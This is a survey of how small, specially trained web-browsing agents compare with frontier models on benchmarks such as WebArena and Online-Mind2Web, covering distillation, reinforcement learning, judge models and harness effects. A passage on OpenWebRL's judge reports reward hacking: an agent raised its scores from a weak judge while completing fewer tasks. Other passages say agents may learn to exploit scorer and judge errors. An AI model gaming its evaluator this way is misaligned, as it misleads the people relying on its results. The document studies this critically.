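WebRL's model had also practised on the test websites, with rewards from a judge trained on the benchmark's scoring rules. It could learn where to find each site's menus and how to phrase answers so that the scoring program would accept them, whereas GPT-4o had to work out both during the test.

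Other reinforcement-learning studies have the same limitation. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) tests models on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite and uses the other 647 WebArena tasks for reinforcement learning. The trained model is therefore tested on new tasks, but on websites it has already seen in training.

### ScribeAgent: a small model with help from GPT-4o

ScribeAgent is a better test of whether training carries over to new websites, because Shen and colleagues did no further training for WebArena.

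Its training recordings of people at work come from Scribe, a browser tool that turns a person's clicks into a written guide. The model learned to write each action along with a short description, for example that clicking "Menu" would show the available food. When a recorded description was too vague, such as "click here", GPT-4o wrote a better one from the screenshot.

On WebArena, ScribeAgent chose the actions and GPT-4o did the rest:

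1. GPT-4o added useful detail to the instruction.
2. ScribeAgent read the page's HTML and proposed several actions. A majority vote and GPT-4o's analysis determined which one to use.
3. GPT-4o matched the chosen HTML element to the accessibility tree, because WebArena accepts only elements from the tree.
4. GPT-4o looked at the new page and decided whether the task was complete.

The 7-billion-parameter version completed 51.3% of tasks this way, and the 32-billion-parameter version completed 53.0%. The best earlier text-only agent, AgentOccam with GPT-4 Turbo, had reached 45.7%.

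| System | Shop | Shop admin | Forum | GitLab | Map | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in every role | 31.9% | 21.3% | 44.7% | 38.2% | 42.6% | 34.2% |
| ScribeAgent 7B with GPT-4o | 48.1% | 35.5% | 70.2% | 58.8% | 51.9% | 51.3% |
| ScribeAgent 32B with GPT-4o | 45.8% | 37.9% | 73.7% | 59.7% | 56.3% | 53.0% |
| AgentOccam with GPT-4 Turbo | 43.3% | 46.2% | 67.0% | 38.9% | 52.3% | 45.7% |

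The first two rows are the most informative because they differ mainly in which model chose the actions. Replacing GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter specialist model added 17 points overall and improved results on every site. The largest gains were on the forum and GitLab, which Shen and colleagues think are most like the websites in the training data.

GPT-4o may have been at a disadvantage in that comparison because the harness was designed around ScribeAgent. It scored 34.2%, 3 points below its best score elsewhere. The combined system still scored about 14 points higher than that best score.

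The 51.3% score still depended on GPT-4o, which clarified the goal, made the actions executable and decided when to stop. Had the small model handled these steps itself, doing any of them badly could have caused a failure. The result shows that a small model can be better than GPT-4o at choosing the next action.

ScribeAgent's lead over GPT-4o was 31 points on recordings from its own dataset and 17 points on WebArena, where the websites were new to it and alternative routes counted as correct. On 500 recorded tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model chose exactly the right element 47.6% of the time, compared with 16.6% for GPT-4o and 22.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

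### Go-Browse: exploring a site page by page

Training a model on particular websites requires example tasks, and hiring people to produce them is expensive. *Go-Browse* (Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) used language models to explore the WebArena sites and generate the examples for about $976.

Earlier systems usually started each exploration from the home page, so they kept finding the same easily reached pages. Go-Browse keeps a list of the pages it has found and returns to them directly. For each page, it does the following:

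1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o explore the page and propose tasks, such as editing a product or going to a related page.
2. Claude attempts each task up to three times, and GPT-4o judges the results. The system drops a task if every attempt fails.
3. Two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, attempt the remaining tasks. They start sometimes from the current page and sometimes from the home page.
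4. Any new pages go on the list for later exploration.

Starting on the right page makes a task easier because the model doesn't have to find the page first. Even Qwen2.5-7B, the model to be trained, produced 29.5% of the successful trajectories. GPT-4o-mini produced 36.6% and Claude 33.9%, so the training was partly distillation from those two models and partly practice on Qwen's own successes.

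After covering 20 pages on each of five sites, Go-Browse had 9,504 successful trajectories for 3,422 different tasks. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on them produced Go-Browse-7B. All the scores below come from the full WebArena benchmark:

| Model | Shop admin | Shop | Forum | GitLab | Map | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 7.1% | 9.4% | 7.9% | 8.7% | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| Go-Browse-7B | 25.3% | 22.4% | 30.7% | 15.3% | 17.9% | 21.7% |
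| GPT-4o-mini | 19.2% | 19.3% | 21.1% | 20.9% | 15.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.7% | 32.3% | 50.9% | 36.7% | 37.5% | 37.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.4% | 37.0% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 47.7% | 45.4% |

Training more than doubled the small model's score, but its 2.4-point lead over GPT-4o-mini could be chance. Gandhi and Neubig's significance test gives a p-value of 0.108, above the usual threshold of 0.05. GPT-4o-mini was also a budget model, and Go-Browse-7B is 16 points behind GPT-4o.

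On the unfamiliar websites of Online-Mind2Web, GPT-4o-mini did better than Go-Browse-7B, completing 9.3% of tasks compared with 5.3%. Go-Browse-7B's slight lead on WebArena therefore probably depended on its having explored those sites.

### Distilling Gemini 3 Pro into a 9-billion-parameter model

A more selective version of the same approach worked much better. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the teacher and Qwen3.5-9B as the student. They modelled the process on how people make datasets, where one person writes tasks, another completes them and a third checks the work.

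First, a language model invented 250 users with different backgrounds and goals. For each user, Gemini explored six sites (the five WebArena sites and a copy of Wikipedia) and wrote two tasks per site, for a total of 3,000 tasks. Because Gemini had explored the sites, it could refer to real products and projects. It also wrote a hint for each task about what success should look like, such as a new file with a certain name in a repository.

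Gemini then attempted each task on a freshly reset site, without the hint or its notes from exploring. Another copy of Gemini read each attempt together with the hint and decided whether the attempt had succeeded. It accepted 2,322 attempts in total, with an acceptance rate of 69% to 85% depending on the site. The student learned to reproduce the teacher's written reasoning and action at each step.

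The hints changed the judge's verdict on about a fifth of the attempts. According to one passage in the paper, the judge rejected 144 attempts that it would have accepted without the hints, but another passage describes the same 144 as attempts that it would have rejected without them. Lù and Reddy haven't compared the judge with human reviewers, so the number of failed attempts left in the training set is unknown.

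### Results on five benchmarks

Lù and Reddy compared their model with published runs of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that used the same BrowserGym agent, page format and scoring. They also tested on VisualWebArena, a companion to WebArena whose tasks depend on images.

| Model | WebArena | VisualWebArena | WorkArena L1 | WorkArena L2 | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 26.3% | 45.5% | 7.5% | 63.8% |
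| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.0% | 22.0% | 56.4% | 38.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 31.0% | 28.5% | 33.3% | 2.2% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 41.5% | 33.9% | 51.5% | 9.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no such training | 41.5% | 37.4% | 57.0% | 18.9% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (the teacher) | 51.2% | 49.0% | 79.7% | 41.6% | 74.7% |

The L2 scores for GPT-4o and Claude cover 147 of the 185 tasks, because the benchmark changed after those runs. Those runs also used an earlier version of BrowserGym.

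The trained model's 10-point lead over GPT-4o on WebArena is probably real. Its 5.5-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 21 of 381 tasks, could be due to chance, as could Claude's 5-point lead on WorkArena L1. Claude's 29-point lead on L2 is much too large to be due to chance.

Qwen3.5-9B matched GPT-4o on WebArena before any browser-specific distillation. Two years of progress in small models therefore contributed as much to the small model's win in 2026 as the distillation did.

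On WebArena, the trained model also matches Qwen3.5-27B, which is three times its size. The larger model leads by 2 to 9 points on the other four benchmarks, none of which supplied training data. Training made up for the difference in size on familiar websites, but only partly on others.

Training closed about half of the student's original gap to Gemini 3 Pro on WebArena and MiniWoB++, 39% on WorkArena L1 and 26% on VisualWebArena. It closed the least, 19%, on the long office tasks of WorkArena L2, where the student had started at only 2.2%.

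The gains were also uneven within each benchmark. On WebArena, they came mostly from two sites:

| Model | Forum | GitLab | Shop | Shop admin | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 54.2% | 30.7% | 30.0% | 26.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 56.2% | 49.5% | 33.3% | 44.9% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.2% | 57.4% | 43.3% | 55.1% | 42.2% |

GitLab and the shop's administration pages have many forms and menus, so knowing the right sequence of pages helps a lot. In one task, the untrained model took ten actions opening filters and then reported the wrong order, while the trained model found the right order from the dashboard in two actions.

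Ordering equipment accounts for more than half of the 18-point gain on WorkArena L1, with success on those tasks rising from 57.8% to 96.7%. When asked to order three laptops, the untrained model found the product but kept changing its options and never placed the order, while the trained model finished in five actions. Success on filtering tasks stayed at 1.7%. On sorting tasks it rose only from 13.3% to 20.0%, compared with 88.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The trained model had evidently learned to complete a familiar kind of form on a new platform, but not to operate ServiceNow's lists.

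### When better imitation makes a worse agent

Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, a 2024 workshop paper, that the model best at predicting an expert's next action is not reliably the best agent.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on successful WorkArena attempts by two larger open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large 2. They varied the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes with each batch of examples, and tracked the model's predictions and its success in the browser.

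On new versions of familiar tasks, the learning rate that gave the worst predictions produced the best agent. On entirely new kinds of task, all the learning rates gave similar predictions, but one model lost almost all ability to do the tasks.

That model did best after 5,120 training examples. By 10,240, it had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning, and it completed only one task. In every attempt at a task about switching users, it began by clicking element "a324", which was the example in its prompt.

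Caccia and colleagues suggest two causes. The model may lose its ability to reason as it learns to copy actions. Its training data also covers only the pages that a competent expert reaches, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. The same lack of practice may have lowered Flan-T5-XL's performance on live websites.

Each result averages only two training runs of one model, so the study doesn't show that worse prediction generally helps. But Lù and Reddy also found that prediction error during training was a poor guide to success. Their other experiments show how much the choice of examples matters:

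| Training data for Qwen3.5-9B | WebArena |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| 285 trajectories | 32.0% |
| 715 trajectories | 37.0% |
| 1,430 trajectories | 40.2% |
| All 2,322 accepted trajectories | 41.5% |
| All 2,999 trajectories, including failures | 37.0% |
| Accepted trajectories, reasoning removed | 33.6% |
| Accepted trajectories, reasoning cut off at 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Trajectories from Gemini 3 Pro with a high thinking budget | 24.4% |

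Adding the rejected attempts lowered the score by 4.5 points, and removing the reasoning lowered it by 7.9. Cutting the reasoning off partway lowered the score more than removing it, perhaps because the student model learned to stop before reaching a conclusion.

The last row is the most surprising, because training made the student worse. The teacher had completed only slightly fewer tasks with the high thinking budget. Lù and Reddy suspect that the teacher kept more of its reasoning hidden and wrote down less that the student could learn from.

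A stronger agent isn't necessarily a better teacher either. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than Gemini 3 Pro on WebArena, but an 8-billion-parameter student scored 27.0% when trained on examples from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.2% when trained on examples from Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro had done worse on most of the sites when generating the examples.

Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem, since the model practises on pages its own actions led to. That fits WebRL's large gain over imitation alone, though WebRL also gave the model many more tasks to learn from.

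### Frontier scores since 2025

The small models' lead over GPT-4o doesn't extend to newer frontier models. According to Gandhi and Neubig, OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent scored 58% on WebArena in January 2025, higher than any of the small models here scored, including ScribeAgent with GPT-4o's help. OpenAI had trained the agent specifically to operate graphical interfaces, so it had specialised training as well as size.

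Lù and Reddy ran their trained model and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same harness, which makes this the fairest recent comparison. Gemini scores 53.8% on WebArena and the trained model scores 41.5%. Gemini is ahead on every site, by 8 points on GitLab and 23 on the forum. The highest WebArena score they list is 71.6%, from OpAgent, a system of several cooperating agents.

The gap is wider on office work. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 79.4% on WorkArena L1 and 40.0% on L2, while the trained model scores 51.5% and 9.7%. On BrowserGym's public leaderboard, GPT-5 scores 79.1% on L1 and 69.4% on L2.

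One newer result seems to point the other way. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 in four setups, and the scoring program passed 26.1% to 30.9% of the model's attempts. WebRL's 8-billion-parameter model had scored 42.4% on the same 165 tasks two years earlier.

Part of the difference comes from the scoring program. The researchers reviewed by hand the attempts scored as failures and found 9 to 14 in each setup that had succeeded, often with a correct answer in an unexpected format. Counting these raised GPT-5.5's scores to between 34.5% and 38.2%. Nobody made the same correction for WebRL, but its training would have taught it which answers the program accepts.

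The harness probably explains more. Untrained Qwen3.5-9B scored only 13.9% in this study, less than half of its 31.0% in BrowserGym, although the two task sets differ. GPT-5.5 could take at most 15 or 25 actions per task. In its best setup, it failed 102 tasks, 32 of them mainly because it scrolled up and down without finding anything new, and another nine mainly because it used commands that the harness couldn't run.

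In one task, GPT-5.5 had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It found the answer, about 3 hours and 24 minutes, by its fourth step, but then repeatedly wrote its final command in an invalid format. WebRL's higher score is therefore weak evidence that a small model is still better at using these websites. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, from a harness that suits general models, are better evidence, and they show the frontier model clearly ahead.

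## Current agents on live websites

Frontier models lead clearly on WebArena, but results are much closer on live websites. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published results on 2 December 2026 in which a 27-billion-parameter model completed 75.3% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 65.8%. However, Opus 4.6 has also scored 90.5% on the benchmark with another harness, and it is no longer a frontier model.

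### The benchmarks and their judges

The Online-Mind2Web benchmark has 300 tasks, such as finding full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. It grades them as easy, medium or hard by the number of steps a person needs. Agents complete far fewer of the long tasks. According to Steel.dev's *Online Mind2Web*, a list of published scores, a 2025 agent built on Claude 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks, 49.0% of the medium ones and 32.4% of the hard ones.

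The best agents now complete about 95% of WebVoyager's tasks, so the benchmark can barely distinguish between strong systems. Odysseys has longer tasks, some involving several websites, and its "perfect" score counts only fully completed tasks. DeepShop has shopping tasks with several conditions, such as a price limit and a particular feature.

People can score these attempts, but most studies use a judge model. The judge typically gets the instruction, the agent's final answer, a record of its actions and some of the screenshots. Xue and colleagues designed a judge called WebJudge for Online-Mind2Web. It lists the requirements in the instruction, selects the relevant screenshots and gives a verdict. Its verdicts match human verdicts about 85% of the time.

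The remaining disagreements don't affect all agents equally. Steel.dev lists two scores for each of these four agents, as reported by Yutori, the company that makes Navigator:

| Agent | Scored by people | Scored by WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

WebJudge scored three of the agents 12 to 14 points lower than people did, but it scored Claude 4.5 about 4 points higher. People ranked Claude 4.0 above Claude 4.5, and WebJudge reversed the order. A 10-point lead can therefore depend on the judge, even on the same 300 tasks.

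### Learning by imitation: MolmoWeb and Fara-7B

Ai2 released the first MolmoWeb models, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters, in early 2026. They receive web pages only as screenshots. At each step, the model gets the instruction, the current screenshot and its ten previous actions, then writes a short thought and an action.

The MolmoWeb models learned entirely by imitation. People recorded more than 30,000 of the training demonstrations. Most of the synthetic trajectories came from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which read each page's accessibility tree and chose elements by number. Software saved a screenshot at each step and converted the chosen element into a screen position, so MolmoWeb learned to imitate from screenshots the actions Gemini had chosen from text. This is distillation from a proprietary model, although Ai2 describes it as training without distilling from other visual web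 agents.

Microsoft's Fara-7B also learned by imitating recorded attempts. The table below compares the two with prompted models. "Marked screenshots" have numbered boxes drawn around the page elements.

| Agent | Step limit | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 100 | 73.5% | 34.1% | 26.2% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 100 | 78.2% | 35.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, accessibility tree | 30 | 74.4% | 34.8% | 45.1% |
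| Gemini 3 Flash, accessibility tree | 100 | 85.6% | 44.8% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o, marked screenshots | 100 | 65.1% | 34.6% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5, marked screenshots | 100 | 90.6% | 57.7% | 49.1% |

*MolmoWeb* emphasises that its 8-billion-parameter model, MolmoWeb-8B, beat GPT-4o. The lead is large on DeepShop but only two tasks out of 300 on Online-Mind2Web, and GPT-4o was nearly two years old when the paper appeared. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 22 points higher than MolmoWeb-8B on Online-Mind2Web.

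Comparing MolmoWeb-8B with its teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, shows how much of the teacher's ability it acquired. The two look about equally good when Gemini has only 30 steps, but Gemini leads by 7 to 13 points when both have 100.

### BrowserForge: one task from each of 200,000 websites

Most trajectory collections cover few websites, so they include many tasks but little variety in page design. Tang and colleagues built BrowserForge to cover more websites. They took addresses from Common Crawl, a public snapshot of the web, and removed dead pages and pages with nothing to do on them.

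For each remaining website, Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, proposed three tasks and picked the most practical one. An agent then attempted that task, with up to 300 browsers running at once. This produced 203,238 trajectories averaging 8.8 steps each. Many of the attempts failed, and the filters kept about 30% of the steps. Of those, Tang and colleagues selected 200,000 for training.

Training on this data raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on Online-Mind2Web from 25.7% to 33.3%, or from 77 tasks to 100. The gain is modest for so much data, and part of it could be chance. Broad coverage does help, since Tang and colleagues found that performance kept rising as they added more of the data.

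### How reinforcement learning on live websites works

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain from training a small model through practice on real websites. The starting model was Qwen3-VL-4B, an open general-purpose model that can process images.

1. **Teach the basics.** Qwen3-VL-235B attempted 15,601 tasks four times each, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. The researchers fine-tuned the small model on only 412 of the successful attempts, choosing short ones from 70 websites.
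2. **Choose practice tasks.** They began with a collection of 292,000 tasks and removed near-duplicates, tasks on unstable websites and tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks. About 2,200 remained.
3. **Attempt each task several times.** The model works in many live browsers at once. The harness retries pages that fail to load, and records whether the website or the model caused a failure.
4. **Judge each attempt.** GPT-4.1 reads the instruction, the answer, the actions and recent screenshots. A successful attempt earns a positive reward and a failed one earns zero. If the model keeps writing invalid commands, the attempt ends with a negative reward.
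5. **Compare attempts at the same task.** The system works out how much better or worse each attempt was than the group's average.
6. **Update the model.** Training makes the responses in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse ones less likely. The updated model then makes the next round of attempts.

The comparison in step 5 uses this formula, where A is the credit for an attempt:

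```
A = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

Suppose the model attempts a flight search four times and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt gets a credit of about 1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. If three attempts succeed instead, each success gets only about 0.6 and the one failure gets about −1.7, so the less common result has the most influence.

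The system discards the attempts at a task when they all get the same reward, because comparing them gives no information. This removes tasks that are too easy or too hard for the model at that stage, and tasks where the website blocked every attempt.

WebRL, described in the previous section, uses a critic to estimate which actions helped. OpenWebRL has no critic and gives every step in an attempt the same credit. A pointless click in a successful attempt therefore also becomes more likely, and this error averages out only over many attempts. To keep each update small, training stops rewarding the model for raising a word fragment's probability above 1.28 times its previous value or lowering it below 0.8 times.

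Training ran for 90 rounds with a limit of 15 steps per attempt, then for 50 rounds with a limit of 30. The model made about 54,000 attempts in total. The main run took about 300 hours of computing time on Nvidia B200 chips.

Pop-ups, network failures and systems that block bots make training on live websites slow and unreliable, so some developers avoid it. *MintAct* (2026) describes an agent that practises on recorded websites and on artificial ones written by a coding agent, all running on the researchers' own machines.

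### What the practice changed

The following results all come from Yang and colleagues' own tests, with a limit of 30 steps:

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before training | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| After imitation | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| After reinforcement learning (OpenWebRL-4B) | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, the teacher | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% |

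Imitating 412 attempts added 15 points on Online-Mind2Web, and practice added another 20. The small model finished ahead of its teacher on all three benchmarks, which would be unlikely from imitation alone. Its 3-point lead on Online-Mind2Web could be chance, but its 8-point lead on WebVoyager probably isn't, because that test has 595 tasks.

On hard tasks, reinforcement learning added 22.3 points when the model had first imitated the teacher, but only 2.3 when it hadn't. A model that almost never succeeds at a task mostly produces groups of attempts that all fail, and it can't learn from those. However, a model that first imitated about 1,900 less carefully chosen attempts soon stopped improving and finished behind the one that had imitated 412 better-chosen ones.

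After practice, the model took an average of 8.9 steps per attempt, down from 14.0. The share of steps in which it tried to work out what was blocking it rose from 14.2% to 23.7%. Agents trained only on clean demonstrations, such as Flan-T5-XL, get little practice at diagnosing obstacles.

OpenWebRL also depends on a particular harness. The model receives only the latest screenshot, along with all its earlier reasoning and a short message about what each action did. When Yang and colleagues trained a version without the earlier reasoning, it scored 41.3% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 65.0% for an otherwise similar version. Leaving out the messages reduced the score to 57.0%. Adding a second screenshot barely changed the score on that benchmark and increased training from about 240 to 400 GPU-hours.

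The choice of judge was just as important. With an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, the agent's rewards kept rising while it completed fewer tasks. It had learned to get high scores from the judge without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. The researchers then trained another 8-billion-parameter judge to reproduce GPT-4.1's judgments. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 attempts, and training with it worked about as well as training with GPT-4.1. However, agreement with GPT-4.1 doesn't guarantee agreement with people, and an agent could still learn to exploit mistakes that both judges make.

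### How OpenWebRL compares with proprietary models

OpenWebRL-4B scored 67.0%, higher than GPT-5 with marked screenshots (57.7%) and OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent (58.3%). But Yang and colleagues took the latter two scores from earlier work, so the browsers, dates and harnesses differed.

One reason for caution is that the teacher, Qwen3-VL-235B, also beat both OpenAI systems on Online-Mind2Web without any OpenWebRL training. Yang and colleagues' setup may simply be favourable, because it uses a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and so prevents many failures unrelated to the model. On WebVoyager, the order is reversed, with GPT-5 at 90.6% and OpenWebRL-4B at 74.1%.

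GPT-5's scores on Online-Mind2Web show how little a single comparison can prove:

| Test of GPT-5 | Score |
|---|---|
| Browser Use harness, Princeton leaderboard | 32.0% |
| With the UGround grounding model, BrowserForge study | 33.3% |
| Accessibility tree, 30 steps | 41.9% |
| SeeAct harness, Princeton leaderboard | 42.3% |
| Marked screenshots, 100 steps | 57.7% |

GPT-5's highest score in the five tests is 26 points above its lowest. BrowserForge-9B's score of 38.0% is higher than two of GPT-5's scores and lower than three, so its 5-point lead in Tang and colleagues' own comparison is weak evidence that it is the better agent. OpenWebRL-4B's score is higher than all five of GPT-5's, which is stronger evidence, although the judges may also have differed.

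### MolmoWeb 2

*Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026) presents Ai2's second family of agents, which range from 4 to 27 billion parameters. Unlike the first MolmoWeb models, they were trained partly by reinforcement learning.

The 9-billion-parameter version of MolmoWeb 2 builds on Qwen3.5-9B. It was first trained in two stages to imitate trajectories from other models, then trained on live websites using the same kind of group comparison as OpenWebRL. The live-website training used about 20,000 tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the judge. At each step, the model's input is one screenshot and a list of up to 30 earlier actions.

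Local Model Watch's *Ai2のMolmoWeb2-9B* (2026) reproduces part of Ai2's table of results. WebTailBench2 is another set of web tasks.

| Model | Online-Mind2Web | Odysseys | WebVoyager | DeepShop | WebTailBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 29.9% | 3.7% | 70.0% | 43.8% | 13.5% |
| MolmoWeb2-9B | 66.8% | 38.5% | 88.5% | 65.8% | 34.5% |
| Fara1.5-9B | 50.9% | 28.5% | 86.8% | 56.2% | 32.3% |
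| OpenWebRL-8B | 28.3% | 9.8% | 74.6% | 65.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 70.7% | 39.2% | 95.4% | 69.1% | 47.3% |
| MolmoWeb2-27B | 75.3% | 46.0% | 94.2% | 68.4% | 41.6% |

The first two rows give the best evidence of what training added, because Ai2 tested the same model before and after. The score more than doubled on Online-Mind2Web and rose about tenfold on Odysseys. Qwen3.5-9B could already handle most WebVoyager tasks before training, so it had less room to improve there. Training helped most with long tasks, where an agent has to keep track of its progress and recover from errors.

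Imitation probably accounts for most of the improvement. According to Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), the 27-billion-parameter model scored 64.8% on Online-Mind2Web before reinforcement learning and 75.3% after it. Its score on Odysseys rose from 37.8% to 46.0%. Reinforcement learning added more in OpenWebRL, probably because that model had imitated only 412 attempts and had more left to learn.

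### Did it beat Claude Opus 4.6?

On Online-Mind2Web, MolmoWeb2-27B leads Opus 4.6 by 9.5 points, or about 28 of the 300 tasks. A lead of that size in a single test is probably not chance. On Odysseys, the scores are 46.0% and 44.5%, which is effectively a tie. Ai2 itself ran Opus on Online-Mind2Web, but the Opus score on Odysseys comes from an earlier report.

GLM-5.3 Flash, a general model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs about as well as MolmoWeb2-27B. MolmoWeb2-27B leads on Online-Mind2Web and Odysseys but trails on the other three benchmarks. Most of the differences are small, and the largest are 7 points on Odysseys and 6 points on WebTailBench2.

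There are also two sets of scores for the 27-billion-parameter model. A post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), points out that a table in the appendix of Ai2's technical report lists lower ones:

| Score for MolmoWeb2-27B | Online-Mind2Web | Odysseys |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 75.3% | 46.0% |
| Appendix | 63.0% | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, for comparison | 65.8% | 44.5% |

Opus 4.6 is ahead on both benchmarks if the appendix scores are used. The 95% confidence interval for the 63.0% score runs from 57.3% to 68.3%, which includes Opus's score but ends well below 75.3%. The forum post suggests that the two sets of scores come from different test settings, which seems likely because the appendix scores are even lower than the main scores from before reinforcement learning. Until the reason is clear, it is safest to treat MolmoWeb2-27B and Opus 4.6 as roughly level.

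GPT-6 Luna provided the rewards for training MolmoWeb 2 and also scored the agents on Online-Mind2Web, which further complicates the comparison. If it tends to accept a certain kind of mistake, MolmoWeb 2 may have learned to make that mistake, whereas Opus 4.6 was not trained with this judge. This could account for some of the 10.5-point gain from reinforcement learning. Rescoring the results with human judges or an unrelated judge model would show how much.

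### Why OpenWebRL scored 67% in one test and 28% in another

Ai2's table lists OpenWebRL-8B at 28.3% on Online-Mind2Web. Yang and colleagues had reported 67.0% for the same model, and 69.7% with a limit of 50 steps.

The lower score is probably an unreliable measure of the model's ability. OpenWebRL-8B scored lower in Ai2's test than Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it was trained from, scored in Yang and colleagues' tests (38.7%). A different judge, blocked pages and changes to the websites could all have contributed.

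A poor fit between the model and the harness is another possible cause. OpenWebRL relies on its earlier reasoning and on the messages about its actions. If Ai2's harness omitted these or presented them differently, the score could have dropped sharply. MolmoWeb 2 is sensitive to such details too. According to the forum post, it loses points if the user's software formats the prompt differently from the training data, even though everything appears to work.

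Local Model Watch notes that MolmoWeb2-9B and OpenWebRL-8B are almost equal on DeepShop, at 65.8% and 65.3%. But Ai2 measured only MolmoWeb2-9B's score itself and took OpenWebRL-8B's from the OpenWebRL study, so these two studies don't establish which small model is better.

### Frontier models in their own harnesses

General models also score much higher in harnesses that suit them. Steel.dev lists these results on Online-Mind2Web, all from mid-2026 or earlier:

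| System | Score | How the developers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use Cloud | 97.0% | Their own judge, which works as an agent |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | OpenAI's own judge, which uses screenshots |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Agent Browser Protocol | 90.5% | Results published for all 300 tasks |
| UI-TARS-2, a specialised agent from ByteDance | 88.2% | Standard conditions, according to ByteDance |

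Opus 4.6 scores 25 points higher here than in Ai2's test. Better software around the model must explain some of the difference, and a more lenient judge could explain some too. Other people can at least check the judge's verdicts, because the results for every task are published. OpenAI hasn't released the data behind GPT-5.4's score.

These scores are not directly comparable with MolmoWeb2-27B's 75.3%, because the judges and harnesses differ. But they are high enough to suggest that Ai2's test understates what Opus 4.6 can do with a good harness. The scores are also at least five months old, and OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 generation, which includes the model that judged MolmoWeb 2. Comparisons with Opus 4.6 are therefore weak evidence of the gap to the frontier in December 2026.

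The leading labs now offer general models that take images of a screen as input and output clicks and keystrokes, and OpenAI describes GPT-5.4's ability to operate a computer as "native". The comparison is increasingly between a large model trained to use computers among many other things and a small one whose final training was entirely on browser use.

The small model's narrower training has drawbacks that these scores don't capture. MolmoWeb 2 can use only a fixed set of browser actions and ignores any new tools described in the prompt. Ai2 trained it on single instructions, without follow-up questions or corrections from a user, and put little emphasis on logging in or paying. Ai2 also had to train it separately to refuse harmful requests. Le Fil IA reports that the 27-billion-parameter model refused 61.9% of such requests in one test before Ai2 added 4,000 examples of refusals, and 95.5%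 afterward.

### Clicking on the right place

An agent that works from screenshots must give the exact position of each click. ScreenSpot v2 tests this ability separately by giving a model a screenshot and a short description, such as "open the settings", and checking whether the point it chooses falls inside the right element. ScreenSpot-Pro uses large screenshots of professional software with many tiny targets.

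Specialised training can make a small model very good at pointing to items on a screen. According to The Decoder's *Ai2's fully open web agent MolmoWeb navigates the web using only screenshots*, an 8-billion-parameter version of MolmoWeb trained for pointing outscored Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent on ScreenSpot. Both of those models date from early 2025, so the result doesn't show how small models compare with current frontier models.

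Ai2 could produce the training data cheaply because the accessibility tree already lists each element and its position. Software turned these lists into more than 7 million pairs of descriptions and click positions. GPT-5 wrote about half the descriptions, and fixed templates supplied the rest. The click positions varied randomly around each element's centre so that the model would learn to recognise the whole element, not just its midpoint.

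Accurate pointing isn't enough to complete tasks, however. MolmoWeb-8B had millions of these examples and still failed almost two thirds of Online-Mind2Web. OpenWebRL-4B did much better after practice with rewards based on whole attempts, never directly on click accuracy. Most failures in the earlier SeeAct experiment also remained when a person did the clicking. Planning and recovery are probably the bigger obstacles on these tasks.

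### Cost per task

A Princeton leaderboard page, *Online Mind2Web*, gives the total cost of running prompted models from 2025 on all 300 tasks. Dividing by the number of tasks, and by the number completed, gives the following:

| Model | Harness | Success rate | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SeeAct | 42.3% | $0.57 | $1.35 |
| GPT-5 | Browser Use | 32.0% | $2.45 | $7.67 |
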